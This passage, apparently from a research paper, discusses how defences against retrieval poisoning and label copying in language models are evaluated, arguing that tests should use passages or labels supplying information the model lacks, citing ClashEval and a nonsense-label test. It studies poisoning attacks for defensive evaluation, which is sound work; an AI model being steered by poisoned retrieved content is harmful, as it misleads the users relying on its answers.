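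Defences against retrieval poisoning have been tested more fairly in one respect, because researchers usually report accuracy on clean passages as well as under attack. Accuracy on clean passages can still miss the problem, since a model may answer many of the questions from its weights without reading the passages. A stricter test would pair questions that the model gets wrong on its own with passages that give the right answer, as *ClashEval* did. The equivalent for label copying is a task where the labels supply information that the model lacks, such as the nonsense-label test. That test revealed damage from steering that would have looked like an improvement in a test with only wrong labels.
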